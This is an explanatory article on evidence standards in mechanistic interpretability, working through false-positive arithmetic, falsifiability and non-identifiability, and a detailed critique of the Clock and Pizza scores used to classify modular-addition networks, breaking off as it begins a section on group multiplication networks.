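# What evidence shows that a metric identifies a learned algorithm in a neural network

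## What it means for a score to identify a learned algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. The most ambitious kind of claim in mechanistic interpretability is that a network has learned a particular algorithm, meaning a particular sequence of intermediate computations.

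Networks contain too many numbers for anyone to read an algorithm off them directly, so researchers often define a metric, or score, which is a single number calculated from the network's internal quantities or its outputs. They name the metric after an algorithm and take a high value as evidence that the network runs that algorithm. An identification claim is the claim that a given range of the metric shows that the network runs one named algorithm and not another. How much a high value supports such a claim depends largely on what other networks would have scored.

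### Networks, training and a small arithmetic task

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. For each input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay the same. The final numbers are called logits. There is one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols), and components called attention heads carry information from some positions in the sequence to others.

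Training starts from random weights. At each step, a program compares the network's outputs on some examples with the right answers, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one step, which researchers save so they can examine that version of the network later. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training with ten seeds produces ten networks, which may not all learn the task in the same way.

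Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. Researchers who train small networks on it usually replace twelve with a larger number, often a prime such as 113, and hold out some pairs of numbers for testing. The task suits the study of algorithms because the set of possible inputs is small, the correct answers are known, and several quite different methods can compute them. It is also a common setting for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and succeeds on unseen ones only later, often abruptly.

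### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher trains a network on twelve-hour addition and finds that some of its activations arrange the twelve numbers around a circle in clock order. She defines a metric for how round the circle is and gets a high value. She might then make any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that the pattern is present in the network. A measurement is enough to support this if it repeats on fresh inputs and the researcher did not find her circle by searching hundreds of views of the activations for the roundest one.

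A researcher who claims that a pattern arose through training needs a comparison, most obviously with an untrained network that has the same architecture and random initial weights, measured in exactly the same way. A metric can pick up structure that comes from the architecture or the inputs rather than from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe, a small classifier fit to a network's activations, that recovered the sentiment of film reviews at better than chance from a language model with random weights. Checkpoints saved during training help show when the pattern formed. A pattern that forms while test accuracy climbs is more interesting than one already present at step zero, although two things can change together during training without either depending on the other.

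A third claim is that the network uses the circle to produce its outputs. Trained networks can contain structure that plays little part in their answers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When other researchers ablated it (removed or neutralised it), the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. Evidence of use has to come from interventions like this one. Barez and colleagues ask for three measurements: how much performance is lost without the component (necessity), how much remains when only that component is active (sufficiency), and whether the intervention leaves other behaviour unchanged (specificity). They want the first two compared with results for random groups of components of the same size.

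For the circle, the researcher can run a sharper experiment by moving the activations for 8 one hour forward along the circle and checking whether the network answers as if it had received a 9. She still needs a comparison, since almost any disturbance will change the outputs somewhat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with claims about how language models explain themselves, sets the standard as a matched intervention that follows the same procedure at the same place in the network but lacks the content of interest. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence for or against the claim.

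The strongest claim is that the network runs this algorithm and not a rival that would give the same correct outputs on the task. Showing that the network uses a circle does not establish this, because there is more than one way to calculate with points on a circle. A researcher also needs an experiment for which the rival algorithms predict different results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims by whether they call for evidence of association, intervention or counterfactuals, and cautions that even the right type of evidence may not establish a unique answer. Researchers often do not address this problem. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal language in the field, calls the omission "validation metric substitution". A team reports a good score on a measure such as how faithfully a proposed mechanism reproduces the network's behaviour,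 and uses it to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the score would identify a single cause.

### Why correct answers do not settle the method

There are at least three ways to do twelve-hour addition. You can look up the answer in a table of all 144 pairs, add normally and subtract twelve if the total is twelve or more, or turn a hand around a dial by one number and then the other and read off where it stops, with twelve standing for zero. All three methods give the same answer for every pair, so you can't tell which one was used from a perfect score, even on a test that covers all 144 pairs.

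Withholding some pairs during training can rule out a table that holds only the training pairs, because that table has no entries for the withheld ones. A network that answers the withheld pairs correctly can't be relying on such a table, but it could still be using either the dial or the subtraction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the distinction. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate stages match the network's activations, layer by layer. They relate this difference to the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. Researchers already have a neural network's full implementation because they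 can inspect every weight, and they can test its outputs to study what it computes, so the dispute is about which algorithm it uses.

Experiments on the network's internals can help distinguish the two methods when their answers are the same. If the network adds and then subtracts twelve when needed, some step must check whether the total has reached twelve. Ablating that step should cause errors on 8 + 7, which needs the subtraction, but not on 1 + 2. The dial method has no such step, so it gives no reason to expect errors to depend on whether the total reaches twelve.

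Nobody can test every input to a language model, and two algorithms that agree on the test set may give different outputs on other inputs. This is a large part of why it matters which one the network has learned. The distinction may seem unimportant in practice with 144 questions, since the outputs are right whichever method the network uses.

### How much a passing score is worth

Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for reasoning from a measured signal back to the process behind it. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on brain measurement, gives the example of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, so an active amygdala does not show that a person is afraid. Reverse inference is reliable only to the extent that the signal rarely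 occurs without the process.

For a metric, the relevant quantity is the false positive rate: the share of networks without the algorithm that the metric nevertheless labels as having it. Suppose that 95% of networks with the algorithm pass, and so do 30% of those that lack it. Suppose too that the researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a network of this type has the algorithm. Among 1,000 such networks, 200 have it and 190 of those pass. The other 800 lack it, and 240 of those pass as well. A network that passes is one of 430, of which 190 have the algorithm. As a single line of Bayes' theorem:

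0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 0.44

Passing a test that catches 95% of true cases raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to about 44%, so the claim is still more likely false than true. With a false positive rate of 1%, only 8 of the 800 false cases pass, and the same result raises the probability to 96%.

| False positive rate | Passes among 200 networks with the algorithm | Passes among 800 networks without it | Probability of the algorithm after a pass |
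|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 760 | 20% |
| 30% | 190 | 240 | 44% |
| 10% | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 1% | 190 | 8 | 96% |

Raising the true positive rate does very little. If every network with the algorithm passed but the false positive rate stayed at 30%, only 200 of the 440 networks that passed, or about 45%, would have the algorithm. Yet a researcher who tries a new metric only on networks she already believes have the algorithm is measuring the true positive rate, which is less useful than the false positive rate.

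The result depends on the starting odds, which are an assumption. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, John Ioannidis's 2005 article on medical research, uses the same arithmetic, in which the chance that a finding is true depends on its prior probability and the test's error rates. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that critics found his assumptions too pessimistic. Readers could make a similar objection to the 1 to 4 odds used here. With even odds, a pass at a 30% false positive rate gives a 76% chance that the claim is true, compared with 44% at 1 to 4. At a 1% false positive rate, the chances are 99% and 96%, so people who started with different odds reach nearly the same conclusion, including those who doubted the claim.

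A metric's false positive rate also depends on which networks lacking the algorithm are counted. For example, 1% of untrained networks might pass, while 90% of networks that run a rival algorithm do. The 1% rate supports the claim that the pattern arose through training, but the 90% rate is the relevant one for the claim that the network runs this algorithm and no other. If the rival scores high because of what the metric measures, training more networks from new seeds won't solve the problem, since the rival will keep scoring high.

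### Metrics that cannot come out negative

In the extreme case, every network passes, whatever it has learned. A pass then leaves the probability that the network learned the algorithm unchanged, even though the researcher would read it as support for that claim. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck on "full" is correct whenever the driver has just filled the tank, and she can discover the fault only by checking the gauge when the tank is low.

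Sometimes the measurement itself is faulty. Leavitt and Morcos discuss saliency maps, images that are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that a network's decision depends on. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced all the weights of trained networks with random ones, and many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without using the network or its training data. People find outlines meaningful, so the maps looked like sensible explanations whether or not they reflected anything in the network.

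The problem can also lie in the researcher's procedure. If she tries one way of calculating the score, drops it when the value is low and tries another, she will probably get a high value eventually. *What Would Falsify It?* calls this a search and does not count its eventual success as evidence. The procedure as a whole could not have come out negative, even though each version of the metric could have.

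Or the claim may be too vague for any number to contradict. This is the centre of the argument that Leavitt and Morcos made in 2020. They held that interpretability research leaned too heavily on intuition and on striking pictures, and too seldom stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Their remedy is easiest to see in an example they work through, about neurons that respond selectively to one feature of the input:

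- Very weak: such neurons are the "foundation" of how the network functions. No observation could count against this, since nobody has said what it would be for them not to be the foundation.
- Weak: if selectivity matters, then selective neurons should exist. An experiment could refute this, but finding the neurons says little about whether they do anything.
- Average: if selectivity in neurons is necessary for the highest accuracy, then ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
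- Strong: ablating neurons selective for, say, curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies instead on patterns spread across many neurons, then removing those patterns should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The strong version includes a rival hypothesis and the predictions that follow from each. It corresponds closely to the last of the four claims about the circle, and the weak version corresponds closely to the first. Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the source of hypotheses and do not ask researchers to give it up. They also see limits in the experiments they prefer. Ablating a neuron in a trained network shows how a network that developed with that neuron behaves without it, but cannot show whether training needed to produce the neuron.

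Some of Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 criticism no longer applies as strongly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that, compared with the methods they criticized, causal and mechanistic approaches more often involve hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It still concludes that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short.

### Four ways for a finding to fail

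A falsifiable claim can still be wrong, and the remedy depends on why. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers found regions that appeared to respond to emotion because they ran a standard analysis without correcting for its large number of comparisons. Interpretability research makes similar mistakes, but the 2025 paper treats them as only one of four kinds of failure.

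*Estimation error*, the problem in the salmon example, occurs when a result depends on the seed, the data or the analysis settings, or is a chance success among many attempts. More runs and ordinary statistical corrections deal with it.

*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network poorly. A researcher who considers only the dial and the subtraction may report the dial because it fits better, even though neither predicts the network's internal behaviour well. The safeguard is to report both which explanation fits best and how much it leaves unexplained.

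A *mismatch between measurement and claim* occurs when a score is accurate but measures something other than what the researcher claims. In the standard case, a probe can read a concept from a network's activations, and a researcher reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Researchers can catch many of these mismatches with well-chosen control networks.

The paper treats *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, as the deepest of the four. In its small example, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who tests candidate mechanisms by switching off everything outside them will find that A alone, B alone, and A and B together each reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because A and B are interchangeable.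 Switching off only A is misleading, because the output stays the same and A looks unused.

A different intervention can distinguish the three candidates. With X at 0, the researcher forces A to 1, and the output becomes 1. Under "B alone", the output would be 0, so that candidate is eliminated. Forcing B to 1 eliminates "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only the two parts together. Repeating the original test, however many times, would have eliminated none of the three.

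In this example, the right intervention was obvious from the design. In a large network, one pathway may take over from another only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates. The paper treats finding them as an open problem.

Some researchers reply that there is no single true algorithm, and that an explanation need only be useful for prediction and control. The paper leans towards this pragmatic view, but its point about identifiability does not depend on that view. Researchers who believe that the network has one true algorithm need evidence that singles it out. They can instead settle for choosing among a few candidates, provided that they report the shortlist as an assumption. A metric that reliably distinguishes the dial from the subtraction supports a choice between those two, but is not evidence against methods outside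 that shortlist.

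## Clock and Pizza: two scores for telling apart methods of modular addition

One way to add with points on a circle is to turn a hand around a dial, but some small transformers appear to use another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the first method Clock and the second Pizza, and defined two scores to tell them apart. Other researchers have since used one of the scores to classify new networks, and one group has argued that the 2023 networks all run the same algorithm.

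### Numbers on a circle

A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of learned numbers. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59, so each network had 59 embeddings, usually 128 numbers long. To see how training had arranged the embeddings, they projected them onto their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. In the networks they focused on, the first two components arranged the 59 numbers evenly around a circle, and later pairs of components showed more circles.

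Each circle has a frequency k, which sets the order of the numbers. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 1, the numbers run in ordinary clock order. With k = 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before it. Several circles help because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another.

### How the two methods add

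The Clock method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described in a one-layer transformer, adds the two angles:

1. Place a and b on the circle at the angles wa and wb.
2. Compute the point at the angle w(a + b), using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c a logit that measures how closely its own point lines up with the computed one.

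For a single circle, the result is:

Clock: Q(a, b, c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This value reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Step 2 multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do because an attention head multiplies the information it carries by a weight that also depends on the tokens.

The Pizza method starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points. On a twelve-hour dial, 8 and 7, 9 and 6, and 10 and 5 all add to 3. Their midpoints lie in the direction of half past seven, at different distances from the centre. The midpoints of 1 and 2, and of 12 and 3, lie in the opposite direction, at half past one. Every pair that adds to 3 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza.

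In symbols, the midpoint is:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction depends on half the sum and its length on the difference. The network still has to double the angle to get from half the sum to the whole sum, but it can do this without multiplying a by b. Absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit that comes out is the Clock logit with an extra factor:

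Pizza: Q(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how trained networks do the doubling. It takes place in the MLP, a layer of several hundred neurons that each output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise (a rule known as ReLU). Each neuron responds to midpoints in a direction set by its own angle φ, and it adds to the logits in a pattern shifted by 2φ. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

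∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum came within 3% to 5% of the exact integral.

The Pizza method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The extra factor is zero there, so every answer gets the same logit. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints very close to the centre and therefore weak logits.

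### What the scores measure

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to the two inputs. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how much the logit changes when each number in that embedding changes slightly. Cosine similarity measures whether two such lists point the same way: it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The score is the average similarity over a set of triples (a, b, c):

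s = average of sim(∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E_a, ∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E_b)

Here E_a and E_b are the embeddings of the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random triples.

An exact Pizza network scores 1 because it first averages the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect. An exact Clock network scores 0. The 2023 paper states only that Clock gradients generally differ, but the score follows from its formula. The two gradients of a Clock logit have equal length and point at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all input pairs.

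*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logit that the network gives to the correct answer, L(a, b). For each difference d between the inputs, take the standard deviation of L over the 59 pairs with that difference. Average these 59 values, then divide by the standard deviation of L over all 3,481 pairs:

q = average over d of std(L at difference d) / std(L over all pairs)

In an exact Pizza network, the correct logit depends only on a − b, so it is the same for all inputs with the same difference, and q is 0. As the difference stops affecting the correct logit, q approaches 1. If the spread of correct logits is similar at every difference, 1 − q² is the share of their variance that a − b accounts for.

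### The 2023 results

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers in detail. Model A had constant attention, where every head gave every token the same fixed weight, and Model B had ordinary attention. Model A scored 99.37% on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while Model B scored 33.36% and 0.85. By the squared measure, the difference between the inputs accounts for about 97% of the variance in Model A's correct logits and 28% in Model B's.

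Model A is therefore close to an exact Pizza on both scores. Model B is further from an exact Clock than its label suggests. With 100 random triples, the gradient symmetricity of an exact single-circle Clock would typically differ from zero by about 0.07 by chance, which is too little to explain Model B's 0.33.

The researchers also kept one circle of each network's embeddings and discarded everything else. With only its first circle, Model A was 32.8% accurate overall, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza method predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the two networks work differently, because the two methods predict different errors.

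The researchers also isolated each of three circles in turn and fitted both formulas to all of Model A's logits. On each circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula for about 75%.

A pure Pizza network would also fit the Clock formula at roughly 75%, so that figure doesn't show that a network partly uses the Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each accounted for 81% of the variance in the other. The formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is 1/2, so the shared fraction of variance is (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81. The evidence for the Pizza is that its formula fits better than the Clock's, at 99% compared with 75%.

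The ranking can reverse when researchers don't isolate a circle first. Yip and colleagues trained constant-attention transformers on the same task and fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network. The Clock formula fitted better, with an R² (the share of variance a fit explains) of 0.98, against 0.86 for the Pizza formula.

Yip and colleagues traced this to a correction for nearly opposite pairs. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). That term supports the correct answer most strongly where the Pizza factor is close to zero. When they kept only the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the Pizza fit rose to 0.99 and the Clock fit fell to 0.85. The network does the Pizza calculation, but the correction makes its final logits look like those of a Clock. Across 151 networks, about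 84% of neurons had their second-strongest wave at double the main frequency.

Zhong and colleagues had seen the same correction in Model A, but removing it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They suspected that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, had made the correction unimportant. They used a weight decay of 2, and Yip and colleagues used 0.01. These values are consistent with that explanation, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

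Distance irrelevance is computed from the complete logits. A strong enough correction removes much of the logits' dependence on a − b, so it could move a network that does the Pizza calculation into the Clock range.

### The decision rule

Zhong and colleagues also used the scores to map which networks learned which method. They mixed learned attention with constant attention in varying proportions and called the share of learned attention the attention rate. The scores classified most networks with a low attention rate as Pizza and most with a high rate as Clock. In wider networks, the shift from Pizza to Clock came at a higher attention rate.

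Drawing such a map requires turning continuous scores into labels. The text of the 2023 paper gives 0 to 0.4 as the typical distance irrelevance for Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for Clock, but the lines on its map come from a classification that puts the boundary at 0.6. Sager and colleagues also use 0.6. A network that scores 0.5 is therefore a typical Clock according to the text but falls on the Pizza side of the plot. For a network to count as Pizza, a − b must account for at least 84% of the variance in correct logits if the boundary is 0.4, but only 64% if it is 0.6.

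The two scores can also conflict. Zhong and colleagues classify a network as Pizza if its distance irrelevance is low, whatever its gradient symmetricity, and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. A network with high values on both is therefore classified as neither. In their experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity near 1, so the scores conflicted for few of the networks classified as Pizza.

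Before either score counts, a network has to pass two filters. It must answer every validation example correctly, which most training runs managed, and its embeddings must be circular. *Circularity* takes the first four principal components of the embeddings and asks how closely each resembles a single wave. If v_j is the position of the number j along a component, the component's value is the largest that any frequency k gives for:

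2 × |Σ_j v_j e^(2πijk/p)|² / (p × Σ_j v_j²)

In the exponent, i is the imaginary unit, and p is 59. Circularity is the average over the four components, and a perfect wave scores 1. Zhong and colleagues required a circularity of at least 99.5%. Models A and B scored about 99.8%, but only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers met the threshold. The shares for transformers with two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%.

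The Clock and Pizza labels therefore describe a minority of the networks that learned the task. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the paper left their algorithms for later study. The filter may also reject some networks whose embeddings lie on circles. If two circles are nearly the same size, principal component analysis cannot reliably separate them and can return mixtures of the two frequencies, which fail a test for single waves.

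The label can also depend on the checkpoint. In one run with full attention, the logits had a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

### Scores that a network can get without learning

Two derivations show what values each score can reach without any learning. They apply the 2023 paper's definitions to simple cases but do not appear in that paper.

Suppose first that a network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else with them. Every logit is then some function F of the sum:

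Q(a, b, c) = F_c(E_a + E_b)

A small change to E_a alters the sum E_a + E_b exactly as the same change to E_b would, so both gradients equal the gradient of F_c at that sum. The cosine similarity between a nonzero vector and itself is 1, so gradient symmetricity is 1 for any weights that give a nonzero gradient, including random weights before training.

For a network of this kind, a high score results from the design, so it is not evidence of what the network learned. It rules out multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, since the network never receives them separately, but it does not rule out Clock logits. With 59 numbers, the midpoint is never exactly at the centre, so its direction always determines the answer, and a large enough MLP could turn that direction into logits that do not depend on a − b.

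Model A does not quite fit this description. It reads its answer at the position of the second token, where a skip connection passes that token's embedding straight on to the MLP. If M stands for the combined effect of the attention heads, the MLP receives:

E_b + M(E_a + E_b)

The gradient for b therefore contains an extra part that the gradient for a lacks. If this extra part is at right angles to the shared part, and the shared part is r times as long, the similarity is r/√(1 + r²). This is 0.71 when the lengths are equal and reaches Model A's 99.37% only when r is about 9. An untrained Model A could thus score well below 1, so the trained model's high score contains some information about its weights. Measuring a few dozen untrained copies would show how much information it contains.

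Adding an equals sign after the two numbers and reading the answer there, as Yip and colleagues do, removes even that information. The skip connection then carries the equals sign, which is the same for every problem. With constant attention, such a network receives a and b only through their sum, so its gradient symmetricity is 1 by design. Zhong and colleagues also ran their main experiment with an equals sign and reported very similar results.

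The second derivation concerns distance irrelevance. Fill a 59 by 59 table of correct logits with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The 59 entries at any one difference have an average standard deviation slightly below σ, because each group varies around its own mean:

σ × (1 − 3/(4 × 59)) ≈ 0.987σ

The standard deviation of the whole table is almost exactly σ, so distance irrelevance is about 0.99. This score puts random numbers well inside the Clock range, further in than Model B.

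Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock, because its correct logits are all equal and the score divides zero by zero. For a trained network close to a Clock, the score describes the small variation that remains in those logits. A high value means that this variation does not follow a − b, which is evidence against Pizza but not positive evidence for Clock.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
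|---|---|---|
| Exact Pizza (calculated) | 1 | 0 |
| Exact Clock (calculated) | 0 | undefined |
| Any network that receives only the sum of the embeddings (calculated) | 1 | depends on the weights |
| Independent random logits (calculated) | not applicable | about 0.99 |
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Model B | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The accuracy filter keeps the random table from counting as a Clock, since the table would answer about one problem in 59 correctly. The circularity filter excludes networks without circular embeddings, but it tests only how a network represents its inputs, not how it computes with them. An accurate network that had circular embeddings but added by some third method would pass both filters. If its correct logits did not depend on a − b, only gradient symmetricity could keep it from counting as a Clock.

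Experiments by Sager and colleagues give an example of positive evidence for a Clock-like method. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with several training rules, and every run with the three main rules had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. Random logits on a table of this size would score about 0.976 or 0.992, depending on which of the two common formulas for standard deviation the program uses, so the score alone could not have distinguished these networks from noise.

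Their other checks could. Adding the Pizza formula to a Clock-type fit improved it by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 on artificial Pizza logits. For two of the rules, the fitted Clock-type function alone classified every held-out pair correctly. Under ordinary training, accuracy was 86% when Sager and colleagues kept only the six strongest input frequencies, compared with 40% when they kept six random ones.

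### The re-analysis of 2025

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that constant-attention and ordinary transformers run the same algorithm. Their argument begins with what they call a simple neuron. Before the ReLU, such a neuron receives one wave in a plus one wave in b:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

They group the neurons that share a frequency and study the shape that the group's values trace out over all pairs of inputs. Their theorem assumes that the two phases, φ_L and φ_R, have the same distribution, and it allows two cases. If the phases are equal in every neuron, two coordinates describe the whole group. These are the coordinates of E_a + E_b, which is twice the Pizza midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the group needs four coordinates, two for each input,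 and the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Neither shape is the Clock's circle. This follows almost directly from the definition of a simple neuron, because cos(w(a + b)) cannot be a function of a plus a function of b. So the theorem rules out the Clock only to the extent that real neurons are simple.

There is good evidence that most first-layer neurons are simple. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) fitted simple neurons to the first layer of MLPs and transformers over a wide range of training settings, and the fits were close. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also carry a term in a + b, which the Clock method would produce. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak extra non-linearity.

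Their most direct evidence comes from a Pizza model and a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. They downloaded both and examined one group of neurons in each. In both models, two principal components accounted for more than 99% of the variance and showed a disc. Neurons in both also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a dependence on a − b that the 2023 paper had treated as distinctive of Pizza models. Because these were the original networks, the results can't be explained by accidental differences introduced by retraining.

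They then trained many more networks of four types: the two transformers, an MLP that adds the embeddings (MLP-Add) and an MLP that joins them end to end (MLP-Concat). The paper reports 703 networks in one place and 703 of each type in another, so the total is either 703 or 2,812. For every neuron, they recorded which input pair (a, b) activated it most. They compared the resulting distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. This distance was roughly 0.02 to 0.03 between the two transformers, compared with 0.29 between the two MLPs.

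They also recomputed the 2023 scores, using all 59³ triples for gradient symmetricity instead of 100 random ones. MLP-Add and MLP-Concat were at opposite ends of both scales, but the two transformers' scores overlapped, so neither score could always distinguish them. They think the scores mainly reflect whether φ_L and φ_R differ.

MLP-Concat is an informative control because it has no attention with which to multiply its inputs. It still has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like Model B. If "Clock" means multiplying the coordinates of the inputs through attention, then the two scores together can give a false positive.

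The case for treating the two transformers as the same is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main text calls the distance between them small under all metrics, but the tables give 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper labels a very strong difference, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, which it labels moderate. These distances are only loosely comparable across measures, but 0.78 is hard to describe as small. The tables also put both transformers far from MLP-Add on these scores, and a caption states that neither transformer performs vector addition, although the main text presents all three models as nearly the same.

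Another problem is that the comparison sorts networks by attention type rather than by algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had trained a wide transformer with ordinary attention that scored 0.995 on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance, which makes it a clear Pizza by their definition. If ordinary attention sometimes leads to Clock and sometimes to Pizza, we should expect overlapping scores even if the metrics work. To show that the metrics fail, someone would need networks whose algorithms are known by other means.

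The re-analysis gives reason to doubt that attention in the Clock models finishes adding the angles before the MLP begins. But it does not explain why, if both networks run the same algorithm, isolating a circle led to errors at particular values of a − b in Model A and not in Model B.

### Which differences count

McCracken and colleagues had proposed a more general way to unify the results, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 8 + 7 is 3 on a twelve-hour dial. The ordinary sum, 15, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and 3 is the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders.

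This does not work exactly for 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar but approximate, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a band of answers that sit close together on its circle. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different band, and only the correct answer lies in all of them. McCracken and colleagues treat Clock and Pizza as two ways of implementing this method.

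Observations could have contradicted this account, because it requires neurons to follow waves and predicts that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this growth over several orders of magnitude. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, the networks also favoured frequencies that divide 66 exactly. But Clock, Pizza and the torus of MLP-Concat all fit the account, so evidence for it doesn't help to choose between them.

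Sager and colleagues make a similar distinction between algorithms and circuits. By changing the training rule, they raised the effective share of first-layer neurons taking part in the calculation from about 60% to 99%. They say the networks have different circuits but run the same algorithm, because the underlying calculation with waves did not change.

Clock and Pizza are different algorithms if we distinguish algorithms by their intermediate computations. Clock produces a point that is the same distance from the circle's center for every pair of numbers, while Pizza produces a midpoint that moves toward the center as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. We need to know which of these a network computes to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing one of its circles. The broader description of both is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn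 for a larger modulus.

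## Group multiplication: rival accounts of the same kind of network

Modular addition is a group operation. Researchers have also trained small networks on groups in which the order of the two inputs matters, and three teams have published different accounts of how those networks compute their answers. All three studied the same architecture on the same task, so differences between the networks cannot easily explain the disagreement.

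### Permutations and the task

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other element unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59.

Rearrangements, or permutations, also form groups. For example, with three cups in a row, let s swap the cups in positions 1 and 2, and let t swap the cups in positions 2 and 3. The product st means "do t, then s". It moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, while ts moves that cup to position 3. The six ways to rearrange three cups make up the group S3. The group in this dispute is usually S5, the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

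The network receives two elements, a and b, and has to pick out their product ab. S5 has 14,400 ordered pairs, and guessing would be right once in 120 tries. The network has one hidden layer, and its logit for a candidate answer c is:

logit(c) = bias(c) + Σ_i u_i(c) × ReLU[l_i(a) + r_i(b)]

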